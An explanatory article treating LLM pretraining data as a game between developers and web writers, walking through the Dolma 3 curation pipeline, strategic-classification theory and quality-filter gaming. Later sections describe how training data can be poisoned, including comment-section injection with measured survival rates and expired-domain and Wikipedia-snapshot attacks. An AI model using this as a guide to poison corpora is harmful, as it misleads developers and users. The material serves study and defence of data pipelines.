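# Pretraining data as a strategic game between AI developers and the people who write the web

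## How web text becomes training data, and who gains by shaping it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, a stage in which it is trained to make these predictions on trillions of words written by other people. What the model learns is stored in billions of numerical parameters, called weights. The developer is the organisation that collects the text and trains the model. A producer is anyone who publishes text that a developer may collect, whether or not they care what models learn.

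Some producers of web text care whether and how models are trained on it. A company may want future models to recommend its products, an essayist may want them to learn an argument, and a newspaper may want payment or may want its archive left out. Strategic text is text that a producer writes, alters, multiplies or places partly to affect what a future model learns. Developers decide which text to collect, discard, repeat and pay for. Each side's outcome depends on the other's choices, and game theory is the mathematical study of such situations.

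### One page on its way into a model

Commercial developers publish little about how they select text. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes almost everything about its Olmo models, including the data, the code and the intermediate versions. Its pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, is therefore a good example of how web text becomes training data. Suppose a maker of hearing aids puts up a page in the spring of 2024 comparing its device favourably with a rival's.

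A crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of what it finds, must first visit the page. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. Dolma 3 draws most of its text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting from 104 of the archive's periodic snapshots, the last from the end of December 2024. An extraction tool then strips the page's code, menus and other boilerplate, leaving plain text.

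The next step applies rules that don't require understanding the content. These rules drop pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or internal repetition, contain common spam phrases, or are not in English. Of 252.6 billion documents, 38.8 billion remain.

Many of those documents are the same page saved in several snapshots. Deduplication first removes exact copies, which leaves 12.8 billion documents. It then groups near-identical documents and keeps only the most recently crawled one in each group, which leaves 9.8 billion. A last pass cuts long passages that recur across the corpus, keeping at least one occurrence of each, and leaves 9.7 billion. This does little harm to the hearing-aid page, because one copy stays in, but the maker loses any benefit from having the same words on fifty sites.

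The page then goes through the quality filter, a classifier that scores each document. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer trains the classifier to distinguish a small collection of text the developer considers good from a sample of ordinary web text. Each web document's score is the classifier's estimate of how likely it is to belong to the good collection, and the developer keeps the top fraction. For Dolma 3, the good examples were mostly conversations with chatbots and sets of instructions with answers, along with ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. Ettinger and colleagues also divided the web pages into 24 topics and used the scores to sort each topic into 20 quality tiers.

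The steps so far make up the curation rule, which determines what documents enter the corpus. A weighting rule then determines how often each one appears in training. To choose the balance of topics, the Olmo team trained many very small models on different blends, measured each on a set of test tasks, and used the results to predict which blend would score best. The chosen blend contained a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within a topic, higher-scoring pages appear more often. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. A page from the hearing-aid maker can therefore appear seven times as often if it scores near the top than if it barely passes.

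Web pages supply 76% of the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or word fragment). Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%. Pretraining runs through this mix roughly once. A shorter stage called midtraining follows, using 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Some web text returns in this stage as multiple-choice questions, which the team had another model write from Reddit threads. Post-training, the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant, uses example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct results. It can strengthen or weaken what the model took from the hearing-aid page, but it does not use the page directly.

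### The players and their moves

The developer wants a capable model at a tolerable cost. Pretraining took more than 90% of the computing power used for Olmo, so the team tried out its data choices on small models and judged them by test scores. None of the steps in the Dolma 3 web pipeline checks whether a page's claims are true. A false comparison of hearing aids can pass as easily as a fair one if it is in clean English and resembles a good explanation.

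Most producers presumably write for human readers and would write the same words if language models did not exist. Their text still affects the game because it dilutes everyone else's. A subject on which they have written very little is a data void, where a small amount of new text can dominate.

Sellers have the most obvious motive to shape web text. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) describes an industry that already advises companies on how to appear in the answers of AI search engines, and those companies also have reason to care what a model remembers. People with ideas to spread have a similar motive. In Marginal Revolution's *Should you be writing for the AIs?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen conjectured that writing for language models might lead them to treat the writer as important and make them more likely to pass on the writer's ideas. Scott Alexander is more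 doubtful in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He argues that if a model averages over everything it has read, one essay will have little effect, and the advantage goes to whoever publishes thousands of related books. If the model instead reasons for itself, a sufficiently capable one will not need the essay. He also expects developers' own training on sensitive subjects such as religion to outweigh the corpus. His objection is strongest for subjects that many people write about, so the hearing-aid maker, with a narrow product and few competing pages, is in a better position than an essayist on atheism.

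States have a motive similar to the sellers', but they promote a narrative instead of a product. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) base their attacker on propaganda campaigns that spread a message widely, but with crawlers as the intended readers. They consider one attacker who uses the model to reach its users with particular claims or recommendations, and another who wants the model to work badly. Both are engaged in data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to cause behaviour the developer does not want. Whether a flattering product page counts as poisoning or marketing therefore depends on what the developer wants.

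Rights holders, such as publishers and authors, want to be paid for their work or have it excluded from training data. How much they can charge depends on what the developer could get without a deal. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its partnerships may include access to non-public material, such as archives and metadata, and that it does not pursue partnerships solely for access to public data. A publisher whose whole archive is open to crawlers therefore has less to offer.

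A producer has five moves, and the pipeline treats them differently.

- **Write** a new page, which must then attract a crawler and pass every filter.
- **Alter** an existing page. Dolma 3 keeps the newest of a group of near-identical documents, so a lightly edited page can replace its older version in the corpus.
- **Multiply** the text. Exact copies collapse into one, but pages that say the same thing in different words may all remain.
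- **Withdraw** the text by blocking crawlers or taking it down. A block placed in 2026 does not by itself delete copies that Common Crawl saved in 2019.
- **Sell** the text, or access to it, under a licence.

Graf and colleagues point out that site owners decide whether outsiders can place text on a page, crawler operators and developers decide what gets collected, and developers decide what is kept after curation. Even a determined producer has only indirect influence on collection and curation.

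### Some terms from game theory

Suppose each hearing-aid maker can publish either one honest page or a large batch of reworded pages. They compete for 10 units of favourable treatment in a future model. If they make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one publishes a batch, it gets 9 and its rival gets 1. A batch costs 3 units to produce. The numbers are invented. Each cell gives A's net payoff, then B's.

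| | B: one page | B: many pages |
|---|---|---|
| **A: one page** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **A: many pages** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the action that serves it best given what the others do. If B publishes one page, A's best response is to publish many, since 6 is more than 5. If B publishes many, A's best response is still to publish many, since 2 is more than 1. The same holds for B, so both publish many pages and get 2, and neither can gain by changing its action alone. A set of actions with that property is a Nash equilibrium. It is "pure" if no player randomises. Some games have no pure equilibrium, and producers in them may go on rewriting indefinitely. The equilibrium here leaves both makers worse off than if each had published one page, a pattern known as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, found a connection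 to the same dilemma in a game where creators choose how good to make their content and whether to share it with a platform's AI.

The table takes the developer's rule as given. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a rule first and the others respond to it. Suppose the developer announces beforehand that it will detect most reworded batches, so that a maker who is alone in publishing one wins only 6 units and the rival gets 4. Against a rival who publishes a single page, a batch now nets 3 and a single page 5. Against a rival who publishes a batch, a single page nets 4 and another batch 2. Both makers therefore publish one page. The developer has changed the outcome by choosing its rule with the makers' responses in mind, without checking any claims about hearing aids.

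Real developers only partly lead in this sense. They rarely publish their filters in usable detail, so producers respond to guesses about them, and much of the text was written before anyone chose the filters. The order can also be reversed, as in *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025), where a content firm first decides how much data to share and the AI company then decides whether to buy data from experts as well.

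### Influence through weights and through retrieval

When ChatGPT or Gemini searches the web before answering, it retrieves pages and cites some of them. Generative engine optimisation is the practice of making pages more likely to be cited. It affects the text the model uses when it answers a question, but doesn't change the model's weights.

Chen and Koudas measured how far the two routes diverge. They collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and later asked ChatGPT and Gemini the questions again in a way that exposed the searches behind the answers. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had just returned. But in 46% of the cases where it named a brand that the question had not mentioned, no cited page named that brand. Many of these brands probably came from memory, but some may have come from uncited pages, because ChatGPT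 consulted about 26 pages per question and cited about three.

Firmer evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT fixed product descriptions and told it that the brand names were random and carried no information. The same description reached its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Memory also affects what ChatGPT searches for. It included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases when the model already associated the brand with the question, and in 11% otherwise. These figures come from small models and two markets, and memory had much less effect in the market of little-known software vendors. Chen and Koudas suggest that a company could gain by changing what a model remembers about it, but they did not test whether anyone can make such a change.

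A producer who tries to shape training data faces a long wait. A search engine can show a new page as soon as it has indexed it, but Olmo 3, released late in 2025, used web text that stopped at the end of 2024 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Commercial developers can be quicker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for a model that went on sale in the European Union on 3 September. Once a page has influenced a model, the influence lasts as long as the model stays in use, and an archived page can enter the next model too. Citations are less durable. Consecutive fortnights shared 40% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website, while fortnights ten weeks apart shared only 14%.

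The effect is also hard to see, unlike a search ranking, which anyone can check by repeating the search. A producer who wanted to know whether a page changed a model's weights would have to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without that page, and nobody outside the developer can do that. Comparing one release with the next can't separate the page's effect from that of every other change. Disclosure helps only a little. For example, OpenAI describes the sites it crawled for GPT-6 Astra by category, such as patent repositories and government resources, but does not name them.

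The developer also cannot easily remove the influence. A search engine operator who finds a misleading page can block the site so that later answers no longer draw on it, but blocking does not change weights already trained on the site's text. Graf and colleagues note that a remedy may require retraining from scratch. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the pretraining stages alone took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 processors. Post-training may hide an unwanted association with less computation, if the developer knows it is there. A block can matter more for the next model. OpenAI applies robots.txt signals, where available, to domains in public datasets such as Common Crawl, though it does not specify whether this removes copies made before the block.

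### Three literatures and a missing model

The theory for this game comes from three fields that were developed for other problems. One of them, strategic classification, studies classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort to change their features and get a better result. The standard example is a loan applicant who rearranges her finances to suit a bank's scoring formula. A writer facing a quality filter is in a similar position, but the field's results concern classifiers that judge people or items one at a time, and applying them to a pretraining corpus needs a separate argument.

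Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are later trained on. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The field's central object is a function, D(θ), that gives the distribution of data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. This setup is close to a Stackelberg game with the developer as leader and the whole environment as follower. The data can change even when nobody is trying to influence the model. For example, drivers who all follow a navigation system's advice can clog the road it recommended. Data-market theory covers what a contribution of data is worth, how to divide payment among contributors, and how sellers respond.

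Related research studies users who jointly contribute, withhold or arrange their data to steer a model, as in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026). Another related literature studies publishers competing for search rankings. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes a game in which each publisher divides one document among several topics and scores a point for each topic on which it ranks first.

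No published model found so far covers the whole game, with a developer who sets curation, weighting and payment rules, producers who have all five moves, and a model that carries the result forward in its weights. The nearest recent one, by Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, shows where the gap lies. It represents documents and answers as points in space and places an AI search engine's answer at

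y = α·c + (1 − α)·z.

Here c is the average position of the documents closest to the question, and z is the platform's own belief, which can stand for the knowledge in a model's weights. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the retrieved documents relative to that belief. Publishers rewrite their documents to win citations, with a penalty that grows as they drift from what they first meant to write. Their rewriting moves c, while z, which producers of pretraining text are trying to move, stays fixed throughout.

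## The quality filter as a test that writers can prepare for

### How a developer builds a quality filter

Running a large language model on every page of the web would be too expensive for any developer, so a quality filter is usually a small, fast classifier. To build one, Nait Saada and colleagues took equal numbers of documents from a trusted collection and a raw web crawl. They turned each document into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for similar documents, and fitted a logistic regression, a formula that converts these numbers into the quality score. A filter doesn't need many training examples. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes the making of a pretraining dataset, reports training one on 400,000 documents, half labelled high quality and half low.

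A language model can also supply the labels. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how the makers of the FineWeb-Edu dataset had Llama 3 grade a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a 110-million-parameter classifier to predict the grade. Developers usually keep pages that score at least 3 or 4.

### What the score measures

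Nait Saada and colleagues show that if the classifier is as accurate as it can be, the score of a page x is

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)).

Here p_HQ(x) is how common pages like x are in the trusted collection, and p_LQ(x) is how common they are in the raw crawl. A page of a kind that is ten times as common in the trusted collection as in the crawl scores 10/11, or about 0.91. A page of a kind that is equally common in both scores 0.5, even if it is typical of the trusted collection. Pages therefore score high when they have the features that distinguish the trusted collection from the rest of the web.

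Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web pages. Stricter selection generally raised the models' scores on a test of school science questions. Yet with most trusted collections, the models trained on the strictest selections became worse at predicting the trusted text itself. The filter had favoured the part of the collection that looked least like the web, and that part happened to resemble the test. In another experiment, they built a trusted collection large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%, while a model trained on web pages that a filter had selected using that collection as a guide scored 53.8%. So the filter is useful to the developer, but not because it recognises good writing in any ordinary sense.

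Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style alone can change the score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. Average scores on three public filters rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the filter, between 5% and a little over 7% of pages went from a score of 2 or lower to reaching the passing score of 3. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas. The effect comes partly from the language model that set the grades. On 100 pages chosen because rewriting had changed their scores most, human raters following the same instructions gave grades 0.77 points lower on average than that model did.

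These numbers come from real pretraining filters, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a model on the rewritten pages. Their rewriter also had no access to the scores, so a writer who tested drafts against a filter could presumably get higher scores.

The format of a page can matter even more. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, describes mixing 35 documents from standard AI tests into almost 100,000 web pages and ranking everything with four filters. One of them, the DCLM classifier, ranked the test material so highly that keeping only the top 5% of pages would make a model about 20 times as likely to be trained on it. The developers of Olmo 2 had used that classifier.

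### The game between a classifier and its subjects

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) gave the standard model of a test whose subjects prepare for it. Their examples are school admissions and spam, and none of their results are about pretraining. Their game can be applied to a developer and a producer as follows.

1. The developer publishes a classifier f, which gives every possible page either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
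2. A producer starts with a page x and may change it to y at a cost c(x, y). The producer chooses y to maximise f(y) − c(x, y). Call the chosen page Δ(x).
3. The developer's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), where h(x) is the true label of the original page.

This is a Stackelberg game with the developer as leader. The true label depends on the original page x, not the changed page y, so every change is cosmetic in this model. Acceptance is scored +1 and rejection −1, so a rejected producer gains 2 by being accepted and changes the page only if the effort of turning it into some accepted page counts for less than 2.

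The main theorem concerns separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Roughly, each page has its own price, and a producer who wants a more expensive page pays the difference. Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that admits children partly by how many books their parents own. Parents who have 50 books and want 100 pay for 50 more. For costs like these, the developer can do no better than to accept every page for which c₂ is at least some threshold s.

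Under any classifier, however complicated, a rejected producer looks for the accepted page that takes the least effort to reach. With separable costs, this is the same page for everyone, the one with the lowest c₂. Let s be that lowest value. A producer with page x gets in exactly when s − c₁(x) is less than 2. Nothing else about the classifier affects who gets in, so the developer could replace it with a threshold of s on c₂ and admit the same producers. The developer then only has to find the best value of s, which it can estimate from labelled examples. If c₁ and c₂ are the same scale and the truly good pages are those above t on it, the best value is s = t + 2, because producers will move less than 2 points on that scale to get in.

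The theorem depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, even ones that behave like ordinary distances, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The theorem may well not cover rewriting text with a language model. If a rewrite costs the same small sum whatever the original page looked like, the cost is not separable. If that sum is also less than inclusion is worth, and a rewrite can reach any score, no threshold keeps anyone out. The modest gains from Wikipedia-style rewriting suggest that a page's content still limits its score, at least when the writer isn't aiming at a particular filter.

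### One threshold for two kinds of writer

Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that the developer wants the texts whose original score is above 0.5, and that raising a score by d costs the producer d. Every producer values inclusion at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, every text that originally scores above 0.3 gets in, because its producer will spend up to 0.2 to raise the score. If the developer moves the threshold to 0.7, only texts that originally score above 0.5 get in. The developer then gets the texts it wants, but producers of texts between 0.5 and 0.7 have to spend money or effort raising their scores even though their texts were already good enough.

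Now suppose that honest writers value inclusion at 0, since they write for human readers and never think about training data, while a propagandist values it at 0.4. With the threshold at 0.7, the filter admits any of the propagandist's texts above 0.3 and excludes honest texts below 0.7. The adjustment that worked before no longer selects the intended texts from either group.

No other threshold fixes this. The developer needs a threshold no higher than 0.5 to keep all the good honest texts, but one of at least 0.9 to keep out the propagandist's texts that started below 0.5. It could apply a different threshold to each kind of writer if it could tell them apart, but it can't do that from the score alone.

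The best compromise depends on numbers. Suppose that both groups' original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly admits 40% of the propagandist's texts, and a threshold of 0.9 wrongly rejects 40% of the honest ones. As long as honest texts are the majority and all mistakes count equally, the developer should leave the threshold at 0.5 and put up with the propaganda. If the propagandist wrote one text in a hundred, raising the threshold would pay only if admitting one of its bad texts did more harm than losing 99 good ones. (Even then, propaganda that scores above 0.5 without any adjustment counts as good in this model, because the label comes from the score and not from the truth of the text.)

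*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) studies subjects who value acceptance differently. Each subject has a number r for how much it wants to be accepted, and r may be negative, as it would be for a newspaper that wants its archive left out. The paper proves that with separable costs, varied preferences do not make a good classifier much harder to learn from examples. With other kinds of costs, finding the best linear classifier can be NP-hard. It is easy, however, if a given change costs every subject the same and every subject who deserves rejection wants acceptance more than any subject who deserves acceptance. A propagandist among indifferent writers comes close to this case. The developer in the example can therefore find the best threshold easily, but even that threshold is poor.

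### What a stricter filter costs honest writers

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a classifier as the average cost that deserving subjects would have to incur to be accepted. Assuming that it costs more to reach a better position and nothing to fall to a worse one, they prove that any classifier more accurate against strategic subjects than the ordinary, unadjusted one also imposes a higher burden. The table applies their measure to the case where every producer values inclusion at 0.2 and scores are evenly spread.

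| Threshold | Lowest original score that gets in | Share of all texts wrongly admitted | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.04 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half of the mistakes while imposing a quarter of the full burden. Milli and colleagues argue for such intermediate thresholds in many settings, such as disaster aid, when the people who deserve help are least able to adapt. Their measure of burden counts the effort of adapting even for people who don't adapt. Most honest web writers won't, so their text will be missing from the training data, and people who read the model's output will share the loss.

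The burden can also fall unevenly. If one group needs twice as much effort as another to make the same change, the gap between their burdens widens as the threshold rises. Milli and colleagues describe a related problem in hiring, where an employer takes grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness and so underrates qualified applicants who are not native speakers. A filter trained on polished English could underrate non-native writers in the same way.

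Evidence about real filters is less direct. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied filters to web text and counted the sentences about identifiable people that each one removed. A quality filter modelled on Wikipedia removed 11% to 17% of them, depending on the gender and origin of the people named. One modelled on web pages recommended by Reddit users removed 33% to 45%. Both removed more mentions of men than of women. These figures describe the people mentioned in the text, not its writers, but they show how much a filter's results depend on the trusted collection it is modelled on.

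### Gaming and improvement

Adapting to a test can make the subject better, as when a student studies for an exam, but Hardt and colleagues assume it never does. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming from improvement by what each causes. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction but not the quality it is meant to predict, while improvement changes that quality for the better. Telling them apart requires knowing what the quality would have been if the subject had acted differently.

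Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can bring about the right kind of effort. An agent in their model divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, and the evaluator sees only the features. In their running example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers raises only the homework mark.

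Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of study adds 1 point to each mark, and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5 points to one mark. If the grade depends only on the test, the student cheats. If both marks count equally, an hour of study adds 1 point to the average and an hour of cheating adds 0.75, so the student studies. But if cheating adds 3 points an hour, half an hour of each kind raises both marks by 1.5. That beats an hour of study on every feature the teacher can see, so no sensible weighting can make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule that rewards higher features can induce the intended effort unless the agent could do better on those features by shifting that effort to other actions. Whenever any such rule works, a simple weighted sum works too.

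A quality filter reduces each text to a single score. If an hour of restyling raises that score more than an hour of checking facts, a producer who cares only about inclusion will restyle, wherever the developer sets the threshold. To reward fact-checking, the developer needs a second measure that rises with fact-checking but not with restyling.

Restyling may not count as gaming, though. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that developers have themselves used Wikipedia-style paraphrasing to improve web text they had already filtered. If models learn more easily from clear, regular prose, a restyled page is better training data even when it adds no information. But if the page makes false claims, restyling would make those easier to learn too. Whether a rewrite is gaming depends on which quality the developer wants, and a filter trained to recognise a trusted collection doesn't specify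 that.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, agents know the rule used to evaluate them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their approach to a pass-or-fail test whose subjects may not fully understand the classifier or how one feature affects another. Those subjects are closer to the position of someone writing for a commercial developer's filter.

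### Keeping the filter secret

Developers increasingly disclose less about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports for methods of removing harmful text and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms and to withhold the code. Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn a rule by watching whom it accepts.

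*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can also hurt the developer. It defines the price of opacity as the developer's error when subjects have to guess the classifier, minus its error when they know it. Suppose that, in the earlier case where everyone values inclusion at 0.2 and the threshold is 0.7, producers believe the threshold is 0.6. Those with texts between 0.6 and 0.7 think they are safe and do nothing, while those between 0.4 and 0.6 rewrite their texts to reach 0.6. The filter rejects both groups, so the developer loses every good text below 0.7, which is 40% of the good texts.

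Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy always increases the developer's error if it changes the result for a share of subjects more than twice the error rate the classifier would have if published. In an experiment with 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each simulated applicant had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. The comparison assumes that the lender has already made the rule stricter because it expects applicants to know it.

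They also prove that secrecy can change a result only from acceptance to rejection. Whether this hurts the developer depends on who was adapting. Most loan applicants would adapt if they could, but honest web writers mostly don't, so secrecy cannot change their results. Suppose the honest writers value inclusion at 0, the propagandist values it at 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. If the propagandist believes the threshold is 0.4, it stops revising too early and the filter rejects everything it should. If it believes the threshold is 0.6, it gives up on texts it could have lifted over the real one. Secrecy helps the developer in both cases, so the loan results don't carry over to a corpus in which only a minority is trying to get in. However, secrecy helps only while the propagandist guesses badly, and anyone can download filters such as FineWeb-Edu's and score drafts on them.

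Producers may also respond to filters that a developer has already replaced. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider a decision-maker who updates a classifier after each subject, while subjects respond to a weighted average of past versions. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the subjects forget old versions. Shao, Xie and Yang prove that hiding the current version can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9, or by the largest number of starting positions from which subjects can reach the same disguise. These results assume that some classifier would make no mistakes against subjects who knew it, but no threshold meets that condition in the example with the propagandist.

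A developer can also reveal only part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two thirds of the subjects deserve acceptance and the rest can imitate them. Imitators lose 0.75 through the effort of imitating and gain 1 if they are accepted. If the undeserving subjects know the rule, they imitate and accuracy is two thirds. If an announcement leaves them thinking that imitation has only an even chance of success, they expect to gain 0.5, which is less than they would lose, so they don't imitate. The paper shows that the right partial disclosure can lead to more accurate decisions than full disclosure, because deserving subjects may learn enough to pass while the others don't learn enough to cheat.

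### Adding chance to the filter

A developer can publish its rule and still leave the outcome uncertain. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example. Half of the subjects are unqualified and start at position 1, and half are qualified and start at position 2. Moving from 1 to 2 lowers a subject's utility by 0.5, and being accepted raises it by 1. Any fixed rule is right half the time, because if it accepts only position 2, everyone moves there. A random rule can instead accept everyone at position 2 and each subject at position 1 with probability 0.5. Moving would then raise an unqualified subject's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which only offsets the utility lost by moving, so nobody moves. The classifier is right about all the qualified subjects and half of the unqualified ones, an accuracy of 0.75.

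The same idea helps with the propagandist. Let the chance of acceptance rise steadily from 0 at a score of 0.3 to 1 at a score of 0.7. Raising a score by 0.1 then adds 0.25 to the chance of acceptance. That gain is worth 0.1 to the propagandist, which only equals the effort of rewriting, so it has no reason to rewrite. The filter now makes some random mistakes on texts scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, which affect 10% of each group's texts if scores are evenly spread. If one text in a hundred comes from the propagandist, this filter is better than a plain threshold of 0.5 once admitting a bad propagandist text is more than about 28 times as harmful as any other mistake. Raising the threshold to 0.9 was better than keeping it at 0.5 only when that ratio was above 99.

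Randomised filters have been used in pretraining before. Nait Saada and colleagues note that OpenAI combined its classifier for GPT-3 with random sampling biased towards high scores. Repetition can work in a similar way if pages appear more often as their scores rise, because the score then affects how many times a page appears, not just whether it appears. But the number of appearances must rise gradually. In the Olmo example where the top 5% of pages appear seven times, a producer near the top has a strong reason to push the score a little higher.

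Braverman and Garg point out that this defence works only if the developer keeps its promise. When no producer has adapted, the scores reflect real quality, so the developer would select better pages by switching to a sharp threshold. Braverman and Garg prove that the developer has this incentive under any randomised rule more accurate than the best fixed one. If producers foresee the switch, they adapt after all. A commitment to use noisier measurements can be easier to keep, because the developer then lacks the information that would make switching worthwhile. The paper's results cover only subjects who differ along one dimension, whereas web pages differ along many.

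### Where the model fits pretraining badly

In strategic classification, each subject submits one item and chooses its form, but a web producer also chooses how many items to publish. This matters most when the filter is randomised. Under the sloping rule, a text with a score of 0.35 has a one in eight chance of acceptance, and the propagandist gains nothing by polishing it. The propagandist can instead publish eight rewordings and expect one, on average, to be accepted. If rewording takes little effort, the rule therefore encourages publishing in bulk. How much placed text gets through real pipelines has to be measured.

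Volume also changes the threshold, because many filters keep a fixed fraction of pages rather than every page above a fixed score. Suppose a filter keeps the top 10% of 1,000 pages, and a producer adds 50 pages that all score near the top. The filter now keeps 105 pages, made up of the producer's 50 and only 55 of the original 100. The other 45 are dropped even though their writers haven't changed them and the filter is working as designed.

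The theory also assumes, as Sundaram and colleagues state explicitly, that the developer learns from clean examples and that subjects adapt only afterwards. But trusted collections often come from the web too. They include posts that Reddit users upvoted and pages they linked to, so a producer may influence the examples that define quality as well as the pages being filtered.

The most serious mismatch between Hardt and colleagues' game and pretraining is in the developer's goal. In the game, every item has a correct label, and the developer gains by getting more labels right. A pretraining document has no such label, because its value depends on what else is in the corpus. The tenth clear explanation of how a hearing aid works adds less than the first, and a poor page may be valuable if it is the only one on its subject. The developer cares about the trained model, which depends on the whole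 corpus. A filter could therefore sort nearly all pages correctly and still let through the few that change the model's answers about a little-known product. A developer with enough computing power may even do better with a looser filter.

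## How much placed text survives curation

A producer who posts text in bulk, expecting filters to discard most of it, needs to know how much will get through. Earlier research on data poisoning mostly did not answer this question. Some teams mixed harmful text directly into training data. Others showed that an outsider could alter a particular source, but did not follow the altered text through the later steps.

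Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined two such sources in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains later expire. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what later users of the dataset download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. The other source was Wikipedia, whose periodic snapshots can preserve a malicious edit even if editors soon undo it. The researchers conservatively estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles. They did not alter any data themselves, and the maintainers of six datasets have since added checks that detect changed images.

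Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents available for Dolma 3, so editing 6.5% of Wikipedia would change about 0.004% of those documents. Graf and colleagues therefore studied the rest of the web, where many pages let outsiders add text through a comment section.

### From a comment section to the corpus

Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that an attempt to place text on a page from a web crawl ends with that text in the corpus:

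P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

The first term is the probability that the page lets outsiders post. The second is the probability that a posted comment survives text extraction. The third is the probability that the page, with the comment on it, then passes the filters.

Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4%. Without posting anything on live websites, they then replaced existing comments with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters used for Dolma 3.

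| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 1,000,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three stages together kept 5.5% of pages, so P(include) is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Deduplication made no difference, but the sample came from a single snapshot, unlike Dolma 3.

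The first term is probably too high, because it counts pages with comments whether or not a stranger could add one. In another count, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. If an outsider could post only on those pages and the other rates stayed the same, P(include) would be about 0.03%. Moderators and spam protection would lower it further.

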